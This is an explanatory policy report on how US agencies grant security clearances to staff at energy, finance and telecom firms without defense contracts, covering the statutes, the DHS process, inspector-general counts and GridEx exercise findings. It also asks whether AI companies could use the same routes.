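# Security Clearances in Energy, Finance and Telecommunications as Precedents for AI Companies

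## How clearances reach people outside defense contracting

US intelligence agencies sometimes discover that a foreign government has broken into a private company's network or is about to try. Their reports are often classified because the details would reveal how the agencies found out, so normally nobody at the company may read them. The engineers who could fix the vulnerability therefore learn less than the government knows, or learn it late. To help companies get this information, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since 2006 sponsored security clearances for some executives and security staff at electric utilities, banks, telecommunications carriers and other firms that run critical infrastructure, including firms without defense contracts.

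Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, are also targets of state espionage, and some have asked for similar access. The infrastructure sectors have two decades of experience with it. How much of that experience applies to AI companies depends partly on what a clearance permits and who decides who gets one.

### Levels, clearances and the bodies that share threat information

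The government classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure would damage national security, Secret if it would cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it would cause exceptionally grave damage. Some intelligence is also designated sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which requires special approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. People may read and discuss SCI only in an accredited room or building called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF).

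A security clearance is a government finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The agency that holds a particular report decides separately whether the person needs it, a decision called need-to-know. A Secret clearance therefore does not entitle a bank's security chief to read a Secret report about gas pipelines. People cannot apply for clearances themselves. A sponsor, the agency that nominates a person or company and justifies the request, has to start the process. A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before it may have access as a company, for instance by storing classified documents on its premises. If a company has no facility clearance, its cleared employees generally have to go to a government building to read or hear classified information.

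Officials can sometimes avoid the clearance process by writing a declassified version of a report, which omits sources and methods so that uncleared people can use it. They also call this version a tear line, after the line on the page below which the shareable text begins. In its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018), DHS wrote that the vast majority of what it shares with private firms is unclassified, so most sharing needs no clearance. Clearances matter for the rest, when a declassified version would arrive too late or lose the detail that makes it worth acting on.

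Several bodies link the intelligence agencies to the firms. The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, coordinates work across them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. Each sector has a "sector risk management agency", the department responsible for it, such as Energy for electricity and Treasury for finance. Older documents call these "sector-specific agencies", a name Congress changed in a 2021 law, according to CISA's *CIPAC Charter* (2022). On the industry side, a sector coordinating council brings together owners, operators and trade associations to advise the government and plan with it. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) does the more routine work of collecting threat information and circulating it among its members.

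### The contractor's route

Defense contractors get access through the work they do for the government. Under Executive Order 12829 of 1993, an agency that wants a firm to do classified work begins with the contract. According to the Commerce Department's *Industrial Security Program* page, the contract documents must explain how and why the contractor will need continuous access, at what level and for which task. They must also state whether the contractor will attend meetings, handle documents or log in to classified networks. The contract then supports personal clearances for the employees on the job and a facility clearance for the company, which includes a review of foreign ownership and influence. The company appoints an employee as facility security officer to keep the clearance records, train colleagues, arrange classified visits and report security problems.

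A utility that sells power to households has no such contract, so it has no contract work that could justify a clearance. In *Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program Request* (2012), DHS described the people it served as those responsible for protecting infrastructure who would not otherwise be eligible under the 1993 order. *Private Sector Clearance Program Request Form* (2018), a DHS notice, widened the description slightly to people without a federal contract, license or grant.

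| | Defense contractor | Private Sector Clearance Program |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A classified contract | A federal official's nomination |
| Purpose of access | Doing work for the government | Protecting the firm's own infrastructure |
| Whom the government clears | The company and its employees | The individual |
| Level | Whatever the contract justifies | Secret, with exceptions case by case |
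| Day-to-day upkeep | The company's facility security officer | DHS |

### From nomination to upkeep

DHS described how the program works in two privacy assessments, which agencies publish when they collect personal data. *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program* (2011) explains the steps more fully than the 2018 update that revised it. Both describe DHS before Congress created CISA in November 2018, so some offices have since changed their names.

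The process starts with a nominator, who may be an official at a sector agency, a DHS sector liaison, a protective security advisor (a DHS official who works with infrastructure owners in the field) or another federal official whom DHS has designated. The nominator looks for people who meet at least one of three criteria: they belong to a sector's leadership, for example as members of its coordinating council; they own or operate critical infrastructure, or are senior corporate officials with the authority to change how it runs; or they are subject matter experts. The nominator approaches the candidate, who is free to decline.

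The candidate and the nominator then complete DHS Form 9014. The form covers the candidate's name, employer, contact details, sector and citizenship, and the level of clearance requested. The most important part is the justification, which covers job title, responsibilities, association memberships and any earlier clearance. To limit the sensitive data it collects, DHS requests the Social Security number and the date and place of birth only after it has decided to sponsor the candidate. The form goes to an assistant secretary of the department for signature. If the assistant secretary refuses or wants a better justification, the form goes back to the program's administrator, who explains why to the nominator, who then tells the candidate.

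After approval, a DHS security office telephones the candidate for the missing personal data and opens an account for them in the federal investigation system. The candidate uses the account to fill in Standard Form 86, the long questionnaire that government employees with clearances also complete, and certifies the answers under threat of prosecution for false statements. The candidate also submits fingerprints and consents to a credit check. As DHS described the procedure, the candidate sends the package both on paper and electronically. DHS runs first checks, including the FBI's fingerprint check, and may grant an interim clearance during the full background investigation. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, did those investigations when DHS wrote the assessments, but the Defense Department took over most of them in 2019.

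DHS's personnel security staff, rather than the officials who sponsor a candidate, review the investigation file and decide whether to grant the clearance. They email the decision to the candidate and the program, which never sees the file. A rejected candidate receives a written explanation of the available remedies, and the program keeps only the candidate's name and sector and the date of the denial.

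A successful candidate must sign Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the United States, before receiving classified briefings. The employer is not a party to the agreement. The program helps arrange the briefings by confirming the person's clearance to the office hosting the visit. It also runs annual training, starts periodic reinvestigations and keeps a roster of everyone it has sponsored.

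Changing jobs complicates this arrangement, because the nomination rests on what a person does at a particular firm. The 2018 DHS assessment does not state a rule for job changes, but the form offers some evidence. Its options for type of submission include "company change" and "reinstatement", along with first applications, periodic reinvestigations and "reciprocity", which means accepting another agency's finding. A security chief who moves from a utility to a bank apparently has to file again with a new justification, and one who moves to a firm outside critical infrastructure may find no official willing to nominate her. The "reinstatement" option suggests that access can lapse in between, and that a returning holder does not always have to start over.

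According to the 2018 assessment, nominators put people forward for a Secret clearance. DHS has published cost figures only for the paperwork. In its 2018 notice, it put the government's annual cost of the form at $242,850, up from $150,852 because of higher wage rates. It estimated that 660 people a year would fill out the form and that each would need ten minutes. That comes to about $368 a form, excluding the cost of any investigation. Applicants receive no pay for their time.

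The estimate of 660 is less impressive than it looks beside the 450 that DHS gave in 2012. For programs already using the form, DHS had just cut its forecast by 200, on the basis of the responses it actually received. It then added 360 for programs new to the form. By this arithmetic the established programs were producing about 300 applications a year where DHS had expected 500. (These are forecasts of applications; inspectors general have counted actual clearances.)

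DHS gives no waiting times in the 2018 assessment or the 2018 notice. The closest figure comes from WaterISAC, the water sector's sharing center, which told its members in *Security Clearance Process Overhaul to Debut Soon* that Trusted Workforce 2.0, a government-wide reform, aimed to bring the average clearance below 80 days. That was a target for federal clearances in general, announced when the backlog was a recognized problem, so it is weak evidence for how long a utility executive waits today.

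### What each legal text adds

The program is older than most of its legal foundations. DHS dates it to 2006, four years before President Obama signed *Executive Order 13549* (2010), which set up a Classified National Security Information Program for state, local, tribal and private sector entities. DHS confused the chronology in its 2018 notice by treating the two programs as the same. Most likely, the order gave an existing practice presidential authority and put DHS in charge of it across the government.

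The order also capped access at Secret unless the sponsoring agency determines, case by case, that an applicant has "a demonstrated and foreseeable need" for something higher, Inside Defense reported at the time. This is probably the most consequential provision in this body of law, because agencies hold much of their most sensitive reporting on foreign hackers at Top Secret or as SCI. Someone with an ordinary program clearance cannot see that reporting until an agency either makes an exception or rewrites the report at a lower level.

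The order did less for firms that might want to keep classified papers in their own offices. Chemical Facility Security News' *EO 13549* (2010), a post on a specialist blog, explains that DHS inspects, accredits and monitors storage sites for state, local and tribal governments but not for private companies. The order put DHS in charge of clearing a utility's security chief, but not of equipping the utility to store secret documents.

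In February 2013, another White House order, Executive Order 13636, directed DHS to speed up clearances for staff at critical infrastructure owners and operators, with priority for infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The order set no deadline for individual applications. It also expanded Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a voluntary program under which the government gives classified technical information to eligible firms or to the commercial providers that protect them. A company whose own executives have no clearances can still benefit if its provider handles the classified information.

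Congress put the clearance program into statute in December 2014. The provision, now 6 U.S.C. 662 (*Clearances*), obliges the Secretary of Homeland Security to offer an application process for clearances under the 2010 order or any successor to it. The process must be open to appropriate representatives of sector coordinating councils and of sector information sharing and analysis organizations (a broader legal category that includes ISACs), owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate".

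Section 662 requires the Secretary to make an application process available, but it does not require anyone to grant a clearance, and it sets no time limit or minimum number. A president can quickly revoke an executive order, but DHS must keep some application process open to private firms as long as section 662 stands. The wording was unchanged in the U.S. Code as of April 2026.

The White House's *Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015), Executive Order 13691, next addressed clearances for companies as well as people. It allowed DHS to enter into voluntary agreements with information sharing organizations, and let its Secretary determine whether those organizations and their members were eligible for "any necessary facility or personnel security clearances" connected with the agreements. A sharing center could therefore, in principle, obtain a facility clearance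 without a classified contract. The industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations call the resulting DHS scheme the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program.

A contractor with access to classified information has a facility security officer. A utility or a sharing center may have nobody with that training, and no revenue from classified work to pay for a security officer. Under a 2020 federal regulation, 32 CFR 117.22 (*DHS CCIPP*), DHS provides the oversight for these organizations and "assumes security responsibilities similar to those of" a facility security officer. Participating entities must cooperate with DHS security officials and comply with the rule, which is otherwise written for contractors.

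The DHS scheme spares firms a fixed cost that would otherwise deter small participants. But it also makes them dependent on DHS to process their paperwork, which they can't speed up by hiring a second security officer, as a contractor can.

Section 117.22 applies to the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, not to every clearance that DHS sponsors, and DHS removed references to that program from Form 9014 in 2018. According to the privacy assessments, DHS staff handle the training, reinvestigations and visits for ordinary individual applicants, so DHS acts as a kind of security officer for them. In practice, DHS has much the same role under both schemes.

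### The legal cover for council meetings

Sector councils also rely on an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a law unrelated to classification. The act regulates groups that federal agencies use to get advice from outsiders and requires, among other things, that their meetings be open to the public. Few companies will describe the weak points of their networks in an open meeting. DHS therefore announced in March 2006 that a new umbrella body, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), would be exempt from the act, according to CISA's *CIPAC FAQ* (2021).

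*ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion article by a former CISA official, says the exemption let councils meet in private and at short notice, choose members for expertise instead of balanced public representation, and skip the act's public recordkeeping. The exemption did not cover the Freedom of Information Act, though many people assumed it did.

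Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. The sector councils survived, but they could no longer give the government collective advice without becoming subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The oil and natural gas sector stopped passing its cyber working group's findings to the government, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

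The clearances did not depend on CIPAC. Section 662 stayed in force, and an official can tell a cleared executive about a threat to her company without convening an advisory committee. The damage was to the forum where cleared people from many firms exchanged information with officials and told them what the sector needed.

On July 1, 2026, DHS published a notice establishing a replacement for CIPAC, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the notice, in which the Secretary "hereby exempts ANCHOR-CI from The Federal Advisory Committee Act". The article presents this as a key difference from CIPAC, which seems to be a mistake, since CIPAC had the same exemption from 2006. The new exemption closes a gap in legal cover that lasted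 nearly sixteen months.

Sources disagree about whether anything else is missing. FDD holds that the new body preserves CIPAC's legal protections. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported that the body lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and quoted Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, who wants the government to address the legal exposure that keeps companies quiet about sensitive incidents. Part of the disagreement may be about terminology. The privileges in the former official's account of CIPAC all come from the advisory committee exemption, and none protects companies from lawsuits or regulators, so "liability protection" may be industry shorthand for being able to meet in private. Until CISA publishes more, a company lawyer would be wise to rely only on the exemption.

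HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* points out that the notice omits many administrative details that were in the old charter, such as meeting procedures and recordkeeping. These will presumably appear in bylaws that are still to be published. One item to look for is a provision on sharing classified information, like the one CISA mentioned when it renewed the old charter (*Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*, 2023).

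The new structure also gives the government more control over council membership. Industry used to choose its own members, but CISA's director now approves or removes them and can appoint others. The arrangement expires every two years unless DHS renews it. Because a council seat is one of the recognized grounds for a clearance, DHS now has a say in both who holds the seat and who gets the clearance that often goes with it.

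### A utility's security chief

Suppose that a mid-sized electric utility with no classified contract has just hired a new head of security. A DHS protective security advisor, who knows the utility from earlier visits, offers to nominate her for a clearance. An official at the Energy Department, which has its own clearance office, could also take an interest. Her seniority alone will not be enough to justify the nomination. If the form says only that she is responsible for corporate security, it could be returned with a request for more detail. A better justification explains that she controls remote access to the utility's substations, can order equipment off the network without asking the board, and represents the company in the electricity sector's ISAC. These details match the criterion of a senior official with authority over infrastructure.

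After the assistant secretary signs, the utility employee gives her Social Security number over the phone, fills out the lengthy Standard Form 86, and submits her fingerprints. If the first checks raise no problems, DHS may grant an interim clearance. If they do, she waits for the full investigation. Until it ends, an official with an urgent classified warning for her utility can give her only a declassified version, if one exists. Starting early matters because a process begun on the day of an attack can't be expected to finish in time to help.

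Some time later DHS emails her that she has a Secret clearance, and she signs the nondisclosure agreement. The program confirms her clearance to the office hosting a briefing for several utilities. She drives to a federal building, leaves her phone outside, and learns that a foreign intelligence service has been entering power companies through one manufacturer's remote-access device, of which her utility owns forty.

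She can use what she learned only in limited ways. She cannot tell the engineers who maintain the devices what she heard, because they have no clearances, and she cannot take the slides back to her utility, because it has no facility clearance. She can ask the briefers for a declassified version with the device's model number and the malicious network addresses, and she now knows enough to press for it and to judge how urgent it is. If the evidence that her own utility is among the victims exists only in an SCI report, she will not see it unless an agency makes the case-by-case exception to the Secret ceiling and brings her into a SCIF. If the next briefing concerns pipelines, her clearance will still be valid, but she may have no need-to-know.

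Two years later, she takes a job at a bank. The utility must get someone else nominated, and she has to file a "company change" through an official willing to vouch for her new role.

### Could DHS sponsor staff at an AI company?

The 16 sectors do not include one for AI. HSToday lists data center operators and advanced technology firms among the industries that do not fit neatly into the structure. An AI company could argue that it belongs in the information technology sector, or that its data centers make it an owner and operator of critical infrastructure, and it may well be right. But a nominator could reasonably doubt whether a security engineer who guards model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model) is protecting critical infrastructure as Congress understood it.

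Section 662 makes it unnecessary to win that argument, because its last phrase, "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate", contains no test of sector, ownership or contract. On the phrase's ordinary meaning, the Secretary could decide that the security staff of frontier AI companies are appropriate applicants. DHS could then process them through Form 9014 much as it processes a utility's staff. Some of them would meet the program's third criterion, subject matter expertise, as it is now written.

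Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Here those items all concern critical infrastructure, so "any other person" might mean only people connected with it. This argument has some force, but less than it would if the statute imposed a burden, because Section 662 only opens an application process and Congress expressly left the choice to the Secretary. An AI company that supplies software to banks and utilities would probably be covered even under the narrow reading.

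ANCHOR-CI may provide a more conventional route to clearances. It allows industry councils for industries that span several sectors and cross-sector councils for shared problems. The former CISA official suggested AI threats as a subject for a cross-sector council. Section 662 names neither type of council, but a company with a seat on one would find it easier to show that its staff are appropriate applicants. CISA's director can now create that seat without waiting for an existing sector to admit the company.

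These routes would give an AI company's staff no more access than the utility's security chief has. They could be cleared no higher than Secret and would face the same need-to-know decisions. Under the 2013 order, the government would process applicants from the priority list of infrastructure first, unless it added the AI company to that list. AI companies with classified contracts can use the contractor's route instead, and the Defense Department has newer routes for technology companies.

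### What the documents leave out

The texts discussed here all concern what the rules permit. They establish that DHS may sponsor a utility's security chief, and probably an AI company's, and which official signs which form. They are not evidence of whether she waits two months or two years for the clearance, or whether anyone contacts her once she has it.

DHS could answer the first of these questions from its own records. The roster it described in 2011 lists the dates when each person's application went to the security staff, when it went to the investigators and when the clearance was granted, so the waiting time can be calculated. The second question is harder because the roster records each holder's role, company and clearance level, but not the briefings they attended or the reports they received. DHS processes classified visits through a separate database, and even a complete log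 of visits would not be enough to establish whether the visitors learned anything they could use.

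## What inspectors general have counted

DHS keeps a roster of the people it has cleared, and outsiders know how many are on it because Congress required a count. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act) required the inspectors general of seven agencies to report jointly every two years on how the government shares cyber threat information. An inspector general is an agency's internal auditor, independent of its management. Among other things, they must report how many security clearances the government authorized for sharing cyber threat indicators with the private sector. An indicator is a technical detail that helps a defender detect an attack, such as a malicious network address or the signature of a harmful file.

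### The Act and its expiry date

The Act doesn't require anyone to share an indicator, or to warn others after receiving one. It protects companies from liability when they share indicators according to its procedures, and they must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

The reporting duty in section 107 covers the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and six departments: Treasury, Energy, Defense, Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security. The inspector general of the intelligence community sends the same 30 questions to the other inspectors general and compiles the results into a joint report, due by December 18 of every odd-numbered year. *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026), by the Treasury's office of inspector general (OIG), reprints the questions. Question 12 asks whether the agency has authorized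 clearances for sharing indicators with the private sector, and question 13 asks whether the number is sufficient.

Congress originally set the Act to expire on September 30, 2025, and later extended it to January 30, 2026. The January date appears in the latest joint report from the intelligence community's inspector general (IC OIG), *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). Congress has since extended the Act to December 11, 2026.

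The reporting duty probably ends with the Act. Section 107 is in the part that expires, and the only exception keeps that part in force for actions authorized and information obtained before the expiry date. The report on sharing in 2025 and 2026 isn't due until December 2027, a year after the current expiry date, though an inspector general could argue that the exception covers it. The Homeland Security inspector general also seems to read the duty narrowly. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) describes it as running until September 30, 2025, the original expiry date.

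Inspectors general could still count clearances under their general audit powers, but they would not be required to. The clearances themselves would continue, since section 662 is a separate law.

### Who is on Homeland Security's roll

People in the private sector held 1,819 active clearances from DHS in 2023 and 1,991 in 2024, according to DHS OIG. The department granted 256 clearances in 2023 and 396 in 2024. The auditors concluded that CISA had accounted for them accurately.

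The total grew by only 172 in 2024, although DHS granted 396 clearances that year, so other clearances must have ended. If both totals are year-end counts, the number is:

1,819 + 396 − 1,991 = 224

That is about one in eight of the clearances active at the end of 2023. It also means more than half of the new clearances in 2024 only replaced old ones.

The auditors don't specify whether these are year-end counts or counts of everyone who held a clearance at any time during the year. In the second case, subtracting the 396 newcomers from 1,991 leaves 1,595 people who carried over from 2023, and the 224 departures took place in 2023 instead of 2024. Either way, DHS has to process a couple of hundred people a year just to keep the number of clearance holders steady. The auditors give no reasons for the departures, but job changes and retirements presumably account for many of them.

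The auditors don't break the total down by sector, employer or level of clearance, so it is unclear how many of the 1,991 work for utilities, banks or telecom carriers. An even split across the 16 critical infrastructure sectors would be about 124 people per sector, and banking alone has thousands of firms. The total may also include people outside the Private Sector Clearance Program, since CISA officials attributed the new clearances to "various DHS information-sharing programs".

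The same officials told the auditors that there were enough active clearances, but apparently didn't explain for what purpose. The auditors published nothing on how many people had applied or how long they had waited.

### Why CISA stopped sharing classified indicators

CISA stopped giving companies classified indicators while the number of cleared people grew. In 2023 it shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of critical infrastructure partners through Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a program that the 2013 executive order had expanded. It shut the program down that December and shared none in 2024. DHS OIG reports that CISA deliberately moved to an unclassified service, having determined that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted".

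This passage is the closest these audits come to a cost-benefit judgment on classified sharing, and the judgment is unfavorable. The decision is decent evidence against feeding classified indicators into security systems, but weak evidence about briefings. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services was a system for detecting and blocking intrusions, which is a different use of secret information from telling an executive that a foreign intelligence service is interested in her company. The word "assumed" also suggests that CISA had no good measure of the successes, which is another reason not to read too much into the decision.

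CISA's unclassified channel, Automated Indicator Sharing, carried far more material. It had about 1 million indicators and defensive measures (techniques for blocking a threat) in 2023 and more than 10 million in 2024. Most of the increase came from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024. It supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the collection for federal agencies. Each share is about 4.4 million items, so the published total probably counts most of the company's contributions twice.

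Meanwhile, the number of participating organizations fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. Treasury OIG found that the Treasury's own security operations center chose not to use the channel because it delivered too many indicators that nobody could act on. A tenfold rise in volume is therefore poor evidence that companies were better protected.

### How the Treasury passes intelligence to banks

The Treasury handles threat information for banks through its Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection, the "infrastructure office" for short. According to Treasury OIG, this office shared no classified information with firms in 2023 and 2024. Instead it issued 118 unclassified products:

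| Product | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Circulars | 61 | Threat information repackaged for the financial sector |
| Indicator notices | 27 | Indicators of malicious activity, passed on as received |
| Cyber threat intelligence and indicators notices | 19 | Information on financial cybercrime, passed on as received |
| Spotlight reports | 11 | Indicators and defensive measures |

Much of the intelligence behind these products starts out classified. The infrastructure office gets it mainly from the Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, with some from the department's financial crimes bureau and from federal law enforcement. According to IC OIG, the infrastructure office looks for threats that banks could act on, the intelligence office verifies the information, and the infrastructure office then rewrites it at an unclassified level and sends it to banks and other agencies.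 Treasury OIG instead says that the intelligence office declassifies the material before the infrastructure office receives it. In both accounts, the intelligence office has to act before its classified material can reach banks in any form.

A bank employee can forward a Treasury circular to engineers who have no clearances, but the Treasury restricts sharing outside the bank. It marked 110 of the 118 products "amber", which limits them to the recipient's organization and its clients, and the other eight "green", which also allows sharing with peers in the sector.

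The infrastructure office repackages intelligence as circulars, according to IC OIG's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023), so the number of circulars is probably the best measure of how much this process produces. The Treasury issued 15 in 2019 and 2020, 11 in 2021 and 2022, and 61 in 2023 and 2024. None of the auditors counted how many began as classified reports.

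They also didn't publish how long declassification takes. Treasury OIG judged that the office had shared all 118 products in a timely manner, but its definition of "timely" is forgiving and includes "as quickly as operationally practical". A footnote gives one example of the delay at the last step. The Treasury's security operations center gave the infrastructure office an early warning on December 30, 2024, and the financial sector received the resulting notice on January 3. The New Year holiday may explain some of that delay, and this warning didn't need to be declassified.

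### Why the Treasury's 308 nominations don't add to the total

The infrastructure office also nominated 308 people for clearances in 2023 and 2024. Adding them to the 652 clearances that DHS granted in those years would count some people twice. According to Treasury OIG, the office nominates people but does not authorize their clearances. IC OIG noted in 2023 that the bank officials who attended classified meetings with the Treasury in 2021 and 2022 held clearances from DHS's Private Sector Clearance Program. Bank employees who receive clearances after a Treasury nomination will therefore normally appear in DHS's figures.

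Some nominations also fail, and others from late 2024 were probably still pending when the year ended. If all 308 had succeeded within the two years, the Treasury's nominees would make up nearly half of DHS's new clearances. I take that as an upper bound, and the real share could be much lower.

### Six years of joint reports

Earlier joint reports extend the figures back to 2019. Those for 2019 and 2020 come from IC OIG's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2021), and the later ones come from the 2023 and 2025 editions.

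| Year | DHS: clearances authorized | FBI: clearances authorized | Energy: active clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 200 | 37 | None authorized for this purpose |
| 2020 | 274 | 24 | None authorized for this purpose |
| 2021 | 236 | 39 | 32 |
| 2022 | 506 | 31 | 67 |
| 2023 | 256 | 12 | Number not given |
| 2024 | 396 | 19 (7 still pending) | Number not given |

DHS's figures more than doubled in 2022 and then fell by half. The department may have rushed to clear people that year because Russia invaded Ukraine in February and US officials worried about retaliation against American infrastructure. Working through a backlog could also have produced this pattern, and the auditors don't explain it. Over the six years, DHS authorized an average of about 311 clearances a year, close to the 300 or so applications a year that its established programs seemed to be producing in 2018 and well below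 the 660 it forecast.

The FBI's numbers were always small, and they fell from 70 in 2021 and 2022 to 31 in 2023 and 2024. Seven of the 31 people were still under investigation when the auditors reported, so "authorized" in these reports can mean that an agency has started the process. In certain operational circumstances, the FBI also gives people in the private sector short-term access to classified information after an abbreviated background investigation. This is probably the most relevant arrangement for a company that discovers an intrusion before any of its staff have clearances, but the joint reports don't show how often the FBI uses it.

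For Energy, the 2025 edition says only that the department "maintained active security clearances" in 2023 and 2024. The lack of a count is disappointing because Energy's total had just doubled. Its earlier figures count clearances in force, so they shouldn't be added to DHS's figures for new clearances. Energy shared no classified indicators in 2023 or 2024, although it had shared them before and still had a process for doing so.

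The Defense Department reported that it did not authorize any clearances expressly for sharing indicators with the private sector. But IC OIG found that the department's Cyber Crime Center gave defense industry partners five classified threat products in 2021 and 2022, and the recipients presumably had clearances through their contracts. The joint reports count clearances by the purpose for which an agency authorized them, so the figures would omit AI company staff who were cleared to work on a defense contract, even if the government also used those clearances to warn the company about spies.

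Agencies can interpret the question loosely. The 2025 edition, for example, lists ODNI among the agencies that authorized clearances for sharing information with the private sector, but the clearances it describes appear to belong to ODNI's own staff.

Of the seven agencies, only the Justice Department reported sharing classified indicators with the private sector in 2024. DHS, Energy, Defense, the Treasury, Commerce and ODNI all reported sharing none. IC OIG writes that some Justice divisions shared classified indicators related to particular hacking campaigns, or briefed cleared people at companies when the situation called for it. Justice was authorizing very few clearances of its own, so it probably relied partly on people whom DHS had cleared.

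### Barriers that clearances don't remove

The Act also requires the inspectors general to identify barriers to sharing among federal agencies. Most of the barriers on their 2025 list are problems within the government, but several affect what companies eventually receive.

The Commerce and Justice departments could not use indicators from classified sources to protect their unclassified systems because they had no way to transfer the data to those systems. The Treasury complained that information from other agencies was typically classified, which greatly reduced its practical value, and that it often lacked context once declassified. One part of the Defense Department sometimes waited weeks for enough information to act on. A utility with one cleared executive is unlikely to make better use of classified indicators than these agencies, which have many cleared employees.

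Treasury OIG nevertheless concluded that no barrier had adversely affected the Treasury's sharing. That conclusion covered the information the Treasury sent out, so it is compatible with the complaint, which was about the information it received. CISA officials also reported no difficulties due to classification, saying that Automated Indicator Sharing carries nothing classified.

IC OIG's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2019) had already listed classification as a problem, and in 2023 the Treasury warned that over-classification could significantly delay or even halt the analysis of indicators. DHS authorized more than 1,800 clearances between 2019 and 2024, but the problem remained. I don't find this surprising, because clearing a person to hear a secret doesn't put the malicious network address into the company's firewall.

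Other barriers come from the companies themselves. According to the Justice Department, some firms expect cooperation with law enforcement to cause trouble with regulators or customers, and some worry about antitrust law. The Energy Department reported that its industry partners were tired of the volume of indicators. More clearances would do little to address any of these concerns.

### What the auditors could and couldn't check

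Much of the evidence in these reports consists of agencies' answers to the common questions. In the DHS audit, the answers often begin with "according to CISA officials". But the auditors themselves examined 30 of the 2,315 classified indicators from 2023 and found that CISA had marked them correctly. They also surveyed 135 participants in Automated Indicator Sharing, but only ten replied, all of them private firms. The ten found the service useful, though participants who liked it may well have been more likely to reply.

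Checking that markings are correct and totals are accurate is useful, but it doesn't show whether the sharing stopped any attacks. None of the 30 questions covers what a company did with the information it received. CISA told the auditors that its exchange systems were not designed to record whether recipients used the indicators or found them useful. The Justice Department doesn't track how often shared information contributes to a prosecution, and its senior prosecutors generally could not recall a case that used such information as evidence.

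Classified briefings are the largest gap in these counts. The auditors ask about indicators and defensive measures, and an official who briefs bankers on a foreign government's intentions may not be sharing either. In 2019 and 2020 the Treasury's infrastructure office held classified meetings with bank officials who had DHS clearances. IC OIG recorded that the information discussed there was "not actionable" and that the office therefore did not pass it on. The 2023 edition lists the Treasury among the agencies that shared either no classified indicators with companies or only unclassified ones, but it also mentions classified meetings with the financial sector. Cleared executives may therefore have attended secret briefings in 2024 even when the Treasury or DHS reports that it shared no classified indicators that year.

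## What grid exercises and congressional testimony showed

CISA officials told their auditors that private companies had enough clearances in 2024. Industry witnesses had earlier told Congress that companies had too few, and the same complaint came out of a national power grid exercise in 2017. Much of the debate since then has been about whether the government should clear more people or rewrite its warnings faster so that engineers without clearances can act on them.

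### How GridEx works

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and Canada. It also runs the electricity sector's ISAC, the E-ISAC, which hosts a security exercise called GridEx every other November. The first took place in 2011, according to SANS Institute's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*.

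Utilities take part for two days from their own offices and control rooms, in what NERC calls distributed play. The E-ISAC supplies a common scenario, which planners at each utility adapt to their own equipment. Staff receive messages about simulated events, such as a failed substation or an unresponsive control system, and work through their emergency plans without touching the live grid. Senior executives and officials discuss the crisis in a separate tabletop exercise. In 2025, distributed play ran on November 18 and 19 and the tabletop on November 20, according to the American Public Power Association (2025), which represents community-owned utilities.

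The 2017 edition, GridEx IV, simulated cyber and physical attacks on control systems, power plants and transmission facilities that caused long, widespread blackouts. CyberScoop's *Electric grid hacking exercise puts spotlight on shortage of security clearances* reports a record attendance of 6,500 people from 450 organizations. NERC also added a pre-exercise training stage, called Move 0, on the reconnaissance that hackers do in the weeks or months before an attack. A classified warning would probably be most useful during this reconnaissance, while a utility can still shut the intruders out.

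After each GridEx exercise, NERC collects participants' observations and publishes a report with recommendations. It published the GridEx IV report on March 30, 2018, according to Defense Daily's *Energy Grid Personnel Lacking Clearances To Access Classified Cyber Attack Info*.

### Too few cleared people at the utilities

NERC found that too few utility employees held the clearances needed to share threat information in the simulated attack, and Defense Daily reported that they could not analyze it either. Utilities staff their control rooms around the clock, so even a company with one or two cleared executives may have nobody on shift who can hear a classified warning or discuss it with a neighboring utility facing the same attack.

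NERC's report advised the government to "plan to quickly declassify information" that utilities need to prevent or respond to attacks. An agency can declassify a warning during a crisis only if it has already decided who will rewrite it and who can approve its release. More clearances, the remedy that NERC's finding might suggest, would have taken months to arrange.

The exercise's design limits this finding. In *GridEx IV Update*, a presentation to state utility regulators, E-ISAC director Bill Lawrence (2018) described GridEx as "an unclassified public/private exercise". Thousands of uncleared employees could therefore take part, but no agency had a real secret to pass on or withhold. The exercise could not demonstrate that a missing clearance made a blackout longer, so the finding was a judgment about what would have happened.

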